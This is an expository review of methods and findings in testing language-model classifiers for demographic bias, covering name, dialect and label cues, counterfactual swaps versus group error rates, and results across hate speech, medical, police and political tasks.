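The figures are differences in the share of "yes" answers, averaged over the models. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable, although the difference wasn't significant in any single model. All 19 rated speakers of AAVE as less hireable, and the difference was significant in 14. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid discrimination by name, which is easy to check and gets a lot of public attention, but have mostly not done the same for dialect. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment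 doesn't test it.

The dialect gaps are very large but may not all reflect the same fault. A question about professional tone is about wording, and the AAVE versions contained forms such as "gon'" and "ain't" that some raters would call informal in any dialect. Törnberg argues that the penalty has no linguistic basis because AAVE is a rule-governed variety. A version in casual Standard English would have helped to separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. The toxicity results are harder to justify because the two versions had the same content. In a separate set of short, angry messages, 18 of the 19 models labelled the AAVE version toxic more often, by 9.1 points on average.

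### What else a cue carries

Names, dialects and past conversations all contain information besides the group they are supposed to signal. One list of White names that Tonneau and colleagues used includes Avrohom, Boruch and Yitzchok, which also suggest that someone is Jewish. Törnberg selected names partly by how closely a language model associated them with each group, and ended up with Rajesh and Alain among the Arab men. Past conversations added even more information, increasing the average prompt from 42 words to between 182 and 288.

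The models also often failed to identify the intended group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked them to guess the race of Black users, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99% of explicit labels, 10% of prompts in dialect, and between 9% and 36% of names, depending on the list. When the cue was past conversations, every model answered "Black" less than 2% of the time. A null result with a cue like this may only mean that the model didn't detect the group. A model doesn't necessarily rely on the same guess when it gives advice, but failing to identify the group when asked is a useful warning sign.

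A model can also react to a cue without identifying the group. OLMo2 never predicted "Black" from dialect, but it suggested salaries about 8% lower when the request was in AAVE. It apparently reacted to the wording rather than to an inferred race. If so, a developer could not fix the problem by hiding users' race from the model.

Translating a prompt into a dialect also changes many more words than swapping a name. A rewording control designed for one cue therefore changes too many or too few words for another, so each cue needs its own control.

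In the same analysis, Llama 3.1 and OLMo2 nearly always guessed that the user was White when a prompt contained no cue, while GPT-5.2 answered "Unknown". An unlabelled prompt may therefore be a reasonable stand-in for a White user with some models but not with others. This also affects the dialect results, because Tonneau and colleagues had no specifically White dialect to compare with AAVE and used ordinary prompts instead.

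#### Indirect descriptions

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a set of test questions, replaces names and explicit labels with characteristics, such as wrinkles to suggest old age, so it can test attributes that a name can't convey. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared ways of assigning personas to the model itself. Models were less likely to describe themselves in stereotyped terms, such as "resilience" for Black personas, when the prompt used a name or an interview format.

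Pan, Raj and colleagues (2025) set out to show in *Beneath the Surface* that explicit tests miss biases that indirect descriptions reveal. Each question gives the start of a scene, such as someone sitting among textbooks, and the model chooses between two continuations. One might imply that the person is good at maths and the other that they are bad at it. A description such as "a grandmother living in a nursing home" replaces the explicit identity label. The score, from 0 to 100 points, is the difference between two identities in how often the model chooses a given continuation.

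GPT-4o scored almost exactly zero on the ambiguous questions of BBQ, an older benchmark with explicit labels. On Pan and colleagues' new questions, the difference was at least 20 points in 44% of the pairs and averaged 69.5 points within those pairs. This contrast doesn't isolate the effect of subtle descriptions, because BBQ lets the model answer that it can't tell, while the new test forces a choice. The scoring also differs. BBQ's score is signed, whereas Pan and colleagues use the absolute difference, which they acknowledge doesn't show whether a choice follows a stereotype or contradicts it.

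Their own test allows a better comparison because it includes several types of description, ordered from implicit to explicit. For gender, GPT-4o passed the 20-point threshold in 707 of 1,547 pairs with the most implicit descriptions and in 701 with the most explicit. If subtlety were the main reason for the high score, these counts should have differed more.

Scores for the smaller models may be mostly noise. With ten answers per question, a model choosing at random would pass the threshold in about half of the pairs and average a 28.6-point difference in those pairs. The three Llama models averaged between 28.2 and 28.8 points. GPT-4o's average is far too high to be explained by noise, but some of its choices could be sensible. For example, a college freshman and a grandmother in a nursing home differ in much more than age, and it's reasonable to expect different things of them when they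 study from textbooks.

### Does each cue answer its own question?

A researcher who uses only explicit labels could reply that labels, names and dialect were never meant to give the same results. For example, a forum moderator may only want to know how a classifier treats comments that contain the word "Muslim", and a different result with names or dialect wouldn't make that answer less valid.

I think this reply is correct but limited. Low agreement between cues is a problem only for someone who claims to have measured a single underlying reaction to a group. Tonneau and colleagues themselves conclude that models respond to particular signals rather than to stable demographic categories. On that view, the low correlations are more a finding about the models than a defect in any one test.

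But the reply justifies only narrow conclusions. A test with explicit labels can support the conclusion that a classifier too often flags harmless comments that mention Muslims, but not that it is fair to Muslims, who also write comments that mention mosques, family names or Ramadan. The reply also applies only to cues that people actually use. Hardly anyone needs to know how a classifier treats "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons", except to study the model.

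A conclusion about a whole group requires weighting each cue's effect by how often the cue occurs in that group. In Törnberg's averages for hireability, names give Black applicants a 3.1-point advantage, while AAVE gives them a 30.5-point penalty. If every Black applicant has a recognisable name, and the dialect effect replaces the name effect for those who also write in AAVE, then the average effect on Black applicants is zero when about 9% of them write in AAVE (0.91 × 3.1 ≈ 0.09 × 30.5) and negative when more do. A test with names alone would show a small advantage in both cases. Even at 9%, it would be odd to call the result fair, because a slight benefit for most applicants doesn't help the few who receive the 30-point penalty.

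### A test with several cues

These results suggest testing each text in several versions. A researcher studying how a model judges fictional characters might start with a story about a CEO who ends a meeting early.

| Version | How the story refers to the CEO |
|---|---|
| No cue | "the CEO" |
| Explicit label | "the Black CEO", "the White CEO" |
| Unrelated label | "the left-handed CEO" |
| Name | Several names for each group |
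| Dialect | The CEO's closing remarks in AAVE, Standard English and casual Standard English |

"The left-handed CEO" is a useful control for markedness because the phrase is also unusual but doesn't mention race. If it causes errors similar to those caused by "the White CEO", the unusual wording is a more likely explanation than racial bias.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend asking the model which group it infers from each version before running the main test. They also advise reporting the results for each cue separately, along with their range, instead of combining them into one average.

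The texts should resemble those that the classifier will process, and the cues should appear where people would naturally put them. Medical notes can state a patient's race in the opening line, while a forum comment might reveal it through a remark about the writer's family. Testers can instead use unedited texts whose writers have stated their own group elsewhere. Kohankhaki and colleagues prefer this because it avoids unnatural phrases. However, these texts differ in content as well as in group, so they don't form counterfactual pairs and a gap may have other causes. Running both kinds of test on the same classifier would show whether the gaps in the edited texts also appear in real ones.

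Each extra cue requires more runs and more checking of edited texts. With a small budget, it is best to test the cue that appears most often in the texts the classifier will label in practice, and to limit the conclusion to that cue.

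## What a passed or failed test says about group fairness

The two versions of each test text differ only in the demographic cue, but real comments about Muslims and Christians also differ in their topics, writers and kinds of abuse. So a classifier can treat both versions of every text alike and still make more mistakes on real comments about one group. It can also make the same number of mistakes on real comments about each group and still fail the test.

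### Passing one test and failing the other

Garg and colleagues argue that a classifier can satisfy equalized odds or counterfactual fairness without satisfying the other. They use an extreme case in which two groups never appear in the same contexts. A classifier might label every real text correctly but get every text wrong once the groups are swapped. It satisfies equalized odds, because its error rates are zero for both groups, but fails counterfactual fairness completely. Another classifier might satisfy counterfactual fairness because its label never changes after a swap, but fail equalized odds because it is right only in the contexts where one of the groups appears.

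Messier data can produce the same conflict. In this invented example, 100 harmless comments mention Christians and 100 mention Muslims. The classifier ignores both words but is more likely to flag comments about politics.

| Topic | Share wrongly flagged | Comments about Christians | Comments about Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 5% | 80 | 40 |
| Politics | 30% | 20 | 60 |
| Total wrongly flagged | | 4 + 6 = 10 | 2 + 18 = 20 |

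Swapping the names of the two groups in a comment never changes its label, so the flip rate is zero. But the false positive rate is twice as high for comments about Muslims, because people on this forum mostly mention Muslims when they argue about politics, and the classifier wrongly flags political arguments more often than other comments.

A group's way of writing can have the same effect as its topics. Most of the models in Törnberg's experiment labelled angry messages toxic more often when they were written in African American Vernacular English. A classifier like that could give a comment the same label with or without the word "Black" and still make more mistakes on comments by Black writers.

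Now suppose that the word "Muslim" doubles a classifier's false alarms on both topics, but comments about Muslims are mostly about holidays.

| Topic | Wrongly flagged with "Christian" | Wrongly flagged with "Muslim" | Comments about Christians | Comments about Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 5% | 10% | 40 | 80 |
| Politics | 30% | 60% | 60 | 20 |
| Total wrongly flagged | | | 2 + 18 = 20 | 8 + 12 = 20 |

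Both groups have a false positive rate of 20%, so a comparison on real comments shows no difference. But in a swap test, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" in the comments about Muslims would cut the false positives from 20 to 10. The people who wrote those comments are twice as likely to lose a harmless comment as they would be if they had written "Christian", even though the overall rates are equal.

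Running the swap on the real comments separates the two influences. Write M and C for the false positive rates on real comments about Muslims and Christians, and M* for the rate on the comments about Muslims after the swap to "Christian". Then

M − C = (M − M*) + (M* − C)

The first bracket is the effect of the word, and the second is the effect of everything else in the comments. For the classifier that reacts to politics, the gap of 10 points is 0 + 10. For the one that reacts to "Muslim", the gap of zero is 10 − 10. The split depends on the direction of the swap, so both directions are worth reporting. Putting "Muslim" into the comments about Christians would raise their false positive rate from 20% to 40%, an effect of 20 points instead of 10.

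The swapped comments should also be ones that somebody might write. Davani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, warn that swaps unlikely to occur in real text can misdirect a fairness evaluation. Garg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the classifier fails only on texts that nobody has written yet, and such a failure matters little until someone writes one. In the invented forum, people write about both groups and both topics, so the swapped comments are plausible.

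### The same split in a hate speech test

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found a version of this with four current LLMs, including DeepSeek Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Preview. The study used HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases about seven groups. Of its templates, 421 exist in identical form for all seven groups and another 132 exist only for some. Of those 132, 81 contain reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves.

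All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on hateful and on harmless text) above 0.95. They appeared to flag harmless text about some groups more often than others, but this gap largely disappeared on the shared templates. Wang and Song attribute this gap to the reclaimed slurs. Only 96 of the shared templates are harmless, so the comparison could have missed a small effect of the identity words. The gap still matters to people whose harmless posts are removed for containing such a slur, even if the group's name isn't the cause.

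On hateful text, however, Hy4 missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than statements about the other groups built from the same templates, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you," for example. In their written explanations, the models tended to read such sentences as personal dislike of one woman, but as attacks on a group when the sentence named, say, trans people. Giving them HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't close the gap.

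For the same models, the gap in false alarms came mostly from the texts, and the gap in misses came from the identity word.

### Training a classifier to ignore identity words

Garg and colleagues also tested how three methods of training a classifier to pass the swap test affect group fairness. They trained small neural networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured fairness on comments from another forum that mentioned identities more often. Of 50 identity terms, they used 35 in training and held out 12 single words to see whether the improvement would carry over to them.

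- **Masking** replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder.
- **Adding swapped examples** gives the classifier extra copies of the training comments with other identity words and the original labels.
- **Penalising score differences** changes what the classifier minimises in training to

  usual loss + λ × average of |g(x) − g(x′)|

  where g is the logit for "toxic", x′ is a swapped version of comment x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

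The table shows the average difference in score between swapped versions of harmless comments, first for the words used in training and then for the held-out words. The last two columns show how much the true negative rate (the share of harmless comments not flagged) and the true positive rate differ between identity words, on average.

| Method | Score gap, training words | Score gap, held-out words | True negative rate gap | True positive rate gap |
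|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped examples | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Masking and a strong penalty almost eliminated the score gap for the words used in training, but the gap for held-out words barely changed. Testing a classifier with the word list used to train it will therefore make it look much fairer than it is.

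Masking and a strong penalty made false alarms more even across groups, roughly halving the gap in true negative rate, but they made detection of real abuse less even, widening the gap in true positive rate by about a quarter or more. The weakest penalty narrowed both gaps a little and halved the score gap. This is probably the most useful result in the table, though the differences are small and reported without confidence intervals.

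Overall performance hardly changed. The AUC, which is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964. This offers limited reassurance because fewer comments in that test set mentioned an identity. On the comments that did, the fairer classifiers caught less abuse.

When Garg and colleagues compared the strongest penalty with ordinary training, they found 83 toxic comments that only the ordinary classifier caught and 20 that only the penalised one caught. Some of this loss comes from comments with asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that they are toxic only because of the group they name. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were of this kind. They call this a large part of the loss, but it leaves 56 comments unexplained. The penalised classifier may have become more lenient towards any comment that mentions an identity.

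Though the penalty applied only to harmless comments, the score gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to represent all the identity words in nearly the same way.

A similar shift appears in Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues' *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025). They trained a Dutch language model on comments with swapped group terms and report that both counterfactual and group fairness improved on average. The share of acceptable comments the model recognised rose from 72% to 81–84%, but the share of offensive comments it recognised fell from 91% to 80–81%, a decline that measuring only false alarms would have missed.

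### When one kind of fairness leads to the other

Anthis and Veitch (2023) show in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to a measure of group fairness, depending on how the data arose. In a setting where the correct label influenced which cases entered the data, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds. In other settings it is equivalent to demographic parity, or to calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same probability in every group. A researcher inferring one kind of fairness from the other therefore has to defend a causal account of the data.

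Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, directly tested the connection between counterfactual and group fairness, though with photographs instead of text. They edited the apparent sex of people in celebrity photos, had human annotators discard bad edits, and tested a classifier that predicted whether each person had blond hair. Training the classifier to represent both versions of a photo alike cut the share of predictions that changed with the edit from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the largest gap between the sexes under equalized odds rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points.

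The researchers' explanation is that the classifier switched to hair length, which correlates with sex in these photos but which the edits were meant to leave unchanged. When they changed only hair length, the specially trained classifier changed 20.4% of its predictions, compared with 15.3% for the ordinary one. A text classifier that can no longer use the word "Muslim" might likewise rely more on "mosque" or on political vocabulary, although this experiment can't show that.

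They also prove a limit on how large the group gap can be. For a counterfactually fair classifier,

|P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ average over c of max |P(Ŷ = y′ | c, g) − P(Ŷ = y′ | c, g′)|

Here c is the part of the input that shows the correct label, and g and g′ are any two values of the part that shows the correlated attribute, such as hair length. The average is over inputs whose correct label is y. In words, the gap between groups can't exceed the classifier's sensitivity to the correlated attribute. The correlated attribute for the invented classifier that is biased against political text is the topic. Changing it moves the false positive rate by 25 points, so the gap could have been at most 25 points, and it was 10.

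This suggests also reducing the classifier's reliance on the correlated attribute. Jung and colleagues did so by training the classifier to match an ordinary classifier's average response to both versions of each photo. The gap under equalized odds fell to 13.2 points, and 4.4% of predictions changed after a swap. Accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 93.1%.

They also tested the reverse, trying five methods designed for group fairness, and concluded that these had little effect on counterfactual fairness. The results on their second set of photos support this, but on the celebrity photos all five methods reduced the share of changed predictions, and the best one more than halved it, to 4.6%. So improving one kind of fairness sometimes improves the other, but developers can't rely on this.

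### Error rates on real comments

Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, measured group fairness directly. They asked Google's PaLM 2 whether real comments from news sites were toxic and compared false positive rates by the group each comment mentioned. The rate was 89% higher for comments about Muslims than for comments about Christians, and 48% higher for comments about Jews. A classifier trained on PaLM 2's internal representation of each comment was more accurate, but its gaps were larger, at 124% and 71%.

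The differences didn't always disadvantage the minority group. When PaLM 2 answered directly, the rate for comments about gay or lesbian people was 10% lower than for comments about the corresponding majority group.

These ratios don't show how many harmless comments the model wrongly flagged. The correct label was "toxic" if even one rater considered the comment toxic, so the false positives are comments that no rater considered toxic.

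The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to be as fair as possible. One version was general, one mentioned religion, and one named the particular group. None solved the problem, and the false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews were still about 40% higher than for Christians. This isn't very surprising, because the model sees one comment at a time, and nothing in a single comment shows how often it wrongly flags comments about each group.

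Statistical corrections worked better. One method trains a small additional model to adjust PaLM 2's probabilities so that harmless comments about different groups get similar scores. This reduced the gap between groups with little loss of performance. For the classifier trained on internal representations, adding the fairness goal to its training generally worked even better.

Prompting can sometimes help, though. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025) improved demographic parity on four datasets by optimising the prompt or carefully choosing its examples. They worked with tables instead of comments, and demographic parity doesn't depend on which predictions are correct.

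Atwood and colleagues' comparison can't show whether PaLM 2 reacted to the word "Muslim" or to the topics of the comments that contain it. Swapping the religions in the same comments would have helped to distinguish these two causes, which need different corrections.

### A correction can make the other test worse

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a correction for models such as GPT-4o, whose internal workings are not public. For news comments grouped by religion, they asked the LLM for the probability of each label and, separately, for the probability that the comment mentions each religion. A small classifier then made the final decision from these probabilities. On several datasets, including the news comments, the correction achieved a better balance of accuracy and group fairness than the uncorrected predictions.

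They did not measure counterfactual fairness, and a correction of this type could easily reduce it. For example, the invented classifier ignores religion but is more likely to flag comments about politics. The simplest way to cut its false positive rate for comments about Muslims from 20% to 10% is to halve its false alarms on those comments, to 2.5% for holidays and 15% for politics. The rates for Christians stay at 5% and 30%. The two groups now have the same overall false positive rate, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" doubles the chance that a harmless comment gets flagged. Reducing false alarms on all political comments would avoid this.

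Xian and colleagues found that the correction usually worked less well without the guesses about group membership, but the news comments were among the exceptions. A developer might therefore achieve equal error rates on those comments without giving the final classifier a direct signal of religion. The researchers also say it is unclear whether reducing an LLM's social biases improves group fairness, which depends on each task's data.

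### Training LLMs to ignore demographic edits

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, in which the LLM learns to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The training made the answers more helpful, but also made them depend more on the race and gender given in the prompt. One cause was the reward model, which gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

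Their best method compares the average reward for answers to the two versions of a prompt and penalises the difference. To make the comparison fair, it first swaps the demographic words in one set of answers and scores both sets under the same prompt. This slowed the growth of the bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but none of their methods stopped the growth completely.

A simpler method, which trained the model to produce similar next words under both versions, did well on benchmarks with fixed answer options but much worse on free-form answers. Two measures of the same kind of fairness can therefore give conflicting results about whether training worked. The evaluation used benchmarks and edited prompts but did not measure error rates on each group's real texts, so the effect of training on group fairness is unknown.

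In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity to make its predictions depend less on race. They report equalized odds only for the unadjusted model, so the paper doesn't show whether the adjustment changed equalized odds.

### What to add to an insertion test

To claim that a classifier treats groups equally in use, a researcher needs real texts for each group as well as edited ones. The real texts should come from the setting where the classifier is meant to be used, and people should choose the correct labels without seeing its output.

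Researchers should report both false positive and false negative rates for every group. They should also make clear whether a text belongs to a group because it mentions that group or because a member wrote it. Atwood and colleagues' figures are for texts that mention a group, so they are of little use in judging how PaLM 2 treats Muslims who write about football.

Real texts about small groups are often scarce, so the comparison needs confidence intervals. With 200 harmless comments per group and false positive rates of 10% and 15%, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference is about plus or minus 6.5 points, so it includes zero. With 1,000 comments per group, it is about plus or minus 3 points.

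The labels used as correct answers need checking too, preferably by people who know how the group writes. If raters mistake harmless slang for abuse and the classifier does the same, the measured false positive rate will not include those errors.

If the error rates differ, swapping the descriptors in those same real texts shows how much of the gap comes from the words themselves. Even if the error rates match, the swap is worth running, because two effects may be cancelling out, and they might stop doing so when the forum's topics change. A developer who has trained the classifier to be invariant to such swaps should test it with descriptors that were not used in training.

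## Results by task and by attribute

Stating a person's race or sex hardly changed the labels a language model gave to police reports. In a test with a similar design, ten models diagnosed patients from written case descriptions, and race appeared to change the diagnosis greatly.

### Race and sex in police reports

Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2025), in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used models to label short accounts that Boston police officers write after stopping or observing someone. The models labelled each account positive, inconclusive or negative for each of four vulnerabilities: mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness.

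For the bias test, the researchers chose 100 accounts that each had one clearly identifiable subject. GPT-4o rewrote each account in 15 versions, combining three settings for sex (female, male, unknown) with five for race (Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, unknown). Llama 8B and Llama 70B then labelled the versions under two prompts each, and GPT-4o under one, for a total of five configurations.

Each effect was the change in the probability of a positive or inconclusive label, compared with the "unknown" version. There were 120 effects (five configurations, four vulnerabilities and six comparisons), and few remained significant after correction. The largest was 5.4 percentage points, for Asian people and alcohol dependence in the smaller Llama model. GPT-4o was 2.8 points less likely to flag alcohol dependence when the person was Black, and 2.0 points more likely when the person was male.

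The homelessness labels show why the choice of baseline matters. With one of the prompts, Llama 70B was 2.1 to 3.4 points less likely to flag homelessness for every stated race than for "unknown". The largest gap between any two stated races was only about 1.4 points. A researcher who compared only "Black" with "unknown" would have reported a racial effect that was mostly an effect of mentioning any race.

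Relins and colleagues judged the effects against the variation between repeated labels of the same account, without a rewording control. The missing control would matter more if the effects were large.

### Race and gender in psychiatric diagnosis

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* used 1,152 invented case descriptions. Half clearly described anorexia, and half were vague enough to suggest depression or another condition. Each had a header giving the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and whether they lived in a city. Ten models from five families had to give a single diagnosis for each case.

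In the clear cases, the models answered "anorexia" almost every time, regardless of the header. In the ambiguous ones, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. They diagnosed anorexia in 46.4% of Asian patients and 25.4% of White patients. Women were less likely than men to receive either diagnosis.

The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to be diagnosed with depression, but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is 2.5, which is still very large.

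The results by sex are strange, though. The higher rate of depression diagnoses for Black patients comes entirely from women and reverses among men. Across all ten models, White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 ambiguous cases. Since the rate for White patients overall was 24.8%, about half of the White men must have received one. Among men, Black patients had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White patients (an odds ratio of 0.48). If the overall rate of 62% for Black patients is right, the models must have diagnosed depression in roughly nine out of ten Black women.

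It seems unlikely that a line in the header alone caused differences this large. The ten models include an older Llama model that diagnosed depression in 62% of ambiguous cases overall, and even that one never did so for a White woman. The clinical text may have differed between groups. The paper describes the text as identical within each matched pair, but it also mentions phrasing options for each part of the description. If some groups got the more depressed-sounding options, the effect of race could not be separated from the effect of symptoms. The case descriptions are public, so this would be easy to check. Until someone does, the size of the effects is best treated with caution.

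Randomness is a much less likely explanation. When the researchers ran 192 of the descriptions at two temperature settings on eight of the models, 97.5% of the diagnoses agreed. They didn't measure how much rewording the header would change the answers.

### Choosing between two children

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, asked about race more directly. Their prompts described two ten-year-olds, for example one White and one Black, said that all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. They ran each of 78 prompts three times on each of seven models and took the majority answer. The models included GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Thinking.

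When both children had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep, the models chose the low-income child over the high-income one in 40 of 42 decisions. They chose the Latino child over the White one in 33 of 42, and the Black child over the White one in 29 of 42. ChatGPT was the exception on race, answering that the risk was equal in 15 of its 18 decisions. DeepSeek and Gemini never gave that answer in any comparison.

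Whether these choices are errors depends on how one reads the prompt. Black and Hispanic children in the United States have higher rates of obesity than White children. But if the difference comes from income, food and neighbourhood, a prompt that holds all other conditions equal removes it, and "equal" is the right answer.

The format also differs from a test with counterfactual pairs, because both groups appear in the same prompt and the model is asked to compare them. A model that picks the Black child here might still give the same risk label to two children described in separate prompts. I wouldn't use these results to predict how a model classifies individual records.

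The answers were also unstable. Adding the same risk factor to both children changed 81 of 252 majority decisions (32%) about which child was at higher risk, though there was no obvious reason for it to do so.

### Race and sex labels on dental X-rays

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a more ordinary format, using images with text labels instead of edited prose. They gave 705 dental X-rays to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the patient's race and sex in two text fields. Each model assessed every X-ray under ten combinations of race and sex and two controls, for a total of 25,380 assessments.

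The researchers detected effects of race in all three models, but every shift on the ordered scales was smaller than 0.06 categories. The largest race effect was in Claude, which gave Black patients a prognosis 0.055 categories worse than it gave White patients. If every change went in the same direction, that would mean moving about one patient in 18 down a category, such as from "good" to "fair". GPT-5.4 recommended treatment that was 0.052 categories more invasive for Hispanic patients. The researchers didn't measure accuracy, so the results don't show which recommendations were better.

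In one control, the fields for race and sex read "Not stated", and in the other the fields were missing. Removing the fields changed GPT-5.4's stated confidence on 369 of the 705 images, or 52%, while filling them in with a race and sex changed it 45.6% of the time. The invasiveness of treatment changed 11% of the time when the fields were removed and 8.2% when they were filled in. Gemini's recommendations also changed at least as often when the fields were removed as when they were filled in.

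Much of the apparent sensitivity to identity may therefore be sensitivity to the prompt's format. Format can't explain the differences between Black and White patients, because the fields were filled in for both, but those differences were under 6% of a category.

### Disability

Researchers have tested disability much less than race and gender. The usual starting point is Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, which predates the use of LLMs as classifiers. Perspective API, the public toxicity classifier, gave these scores:

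| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a person. | 0.08 |
| I am a tall person. | 0.03 |
| I am a blind person. | 0.39 |
| I am a deaf person. | 0.44 |
| I am a person with mental illness. | 0.62 |

"Tall" is a handy control here, since it shows that adding just any description doesn't raise the score.

The researchers also took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with each of 56 phrases for disabled people. Phrases that disability organisations recommend, such as "a person with depression", raised the average score by 0.007, while phrases they advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. Part of the larger increase may be justified, because some of the discouraged phrases are used as insults.

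The effect was much smaller in real sentences than in the short examples, probably because a single phrase matters less among many other words. Some kinds of disability had a stronger effect than others, even with recommended phrases. The likely source was how people write about disability online. In a large set of comments, raters had marked 21% of those mentioning mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The comments mentioning mental illness also often discussed guns, homelessness and drugs.

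The best recent evidence is indirect. Wang and Song tested four models from 2026 on hate speech templates covering seven groups, including disabled people. None of the models missed hate against disabled people at a clearly different rate from hate against the other groups. But Hutchinson and colleagues were worried about classifiers flagging harmless comments, which a test of missed hate doesn't measure. The single category "disabled people" could also hide differences like the one between "blind" and "mental illness".

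*AccessEval* (2025) added disabilities to users' questions and scored the answers. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56% of the answers to the versions with a disability scored lower on how favourably they portrayed people, not far above the 50% expected by chance if there were no ties. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared models' ratings of ableist comments with those of disabled people, and found that LLMs agreed closely on openly hostile comments but did poorly on implicit ones. Neither study inserts a disability into a text for the model to label. The short-story experiment did, but gave no separate figure for disability.

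### Religion

Direct tests of religion are also scarce, and the effects they report look small. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, reports toxicity scores of 0.42 for "Being Muslim is fun", 0.40 for the same sentence with "Jewish" and 0.36 with "Christian". A site that removed comments scoring above 0.5 would keep all three.

Some of that audit's swaps in longer comments are less convincing. One comment complains that the Muslim world is ripping off Christians. The swapped version complains that the Christian world is ripping off Christians, which makes little sense, so a change in score could reflect the incoherence as much as the religion. The word list also pairs "Arabic" with "Christian", which mixes up language and religion.

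In the templates that Wang and Song used, the models didn't miss hate against Muslims at a clearly different rate from hate against other groups. However, Muslims were the only religious group in the templates, so the results compare them with groups such as women and immigrants, and can't show whether a model detects hate against Muslims as reliably as hate against Christians.

There is slightly more evidence for classifiers trained on labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues measured their Dutch hate speech models separately for seven categories, including religion and ideology. Training on swapped examples made scores more even for harmless templates, but less even for toxic ones in every category except age.

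### Political affiliation

In the largest test on politics, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025) put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news. In one sentence, the person named "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". Models had to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative about the person named, and the label shouldn't depend on who that person is. Seven models working in six languages produced nearly 25 million labels.

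They measured how much the labels changed with the name as

IC = (1/m) Σᵢ H(Yᵢ)

where m is the number of sentences and H(Yᵢ) is the entropy of the labels that sentence i receives across all the names. It is zero if every name gets the same label. If 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral", it is about 0.47 (with logarithms to base 2). No combination of model and language scored zero.

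The models labelled sentences more positively when the politician named was from the left, centre-left or centre, and more negatively when the politician was from the right, especially the far right. This happened in all six languages, most strongly in English, French and Spanish.

As a control, the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country. Most of the pattern disappeared, so demographics can't explain much of it, and the researchers conclude that political attributes are the main cause. But an invented name removes the politician's fame and reputation along with the party. If newspapers write more harshly about far-right leaders, a model may have learned to associate those names with criticism without reacting to "far right" itself. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model would label a sentence about an unknown voter described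 as "a lifelong Republican".

Stance classification is the least studied of the three tasks. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of only one earlier study of bias against social groups in this task, and it was about gender. They sorted real, unedited posts by dialect and by how hard they were to read, then compared how often five older models identified the correct stance in each group.

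The average gap between African American Vernacular English and Standard American English ranged from 0.04 to 0.09, depending on the model. This is close to noise, since I would expect an average gap of 0.04 or 0.05 even from an unbiased model with samples this small. The 339 posts in African American Vernacular English were divided among three politicians and two stances, leaving only about 56 per comparison. The paper's abstract lists a link between African American dialect and opposition to Donald Trump among its significant stereotypes, but the results section attributes it to one model and describes it as low in magnitude. Reading difficulty had a larger effect, with average gaps of up to 0.20.

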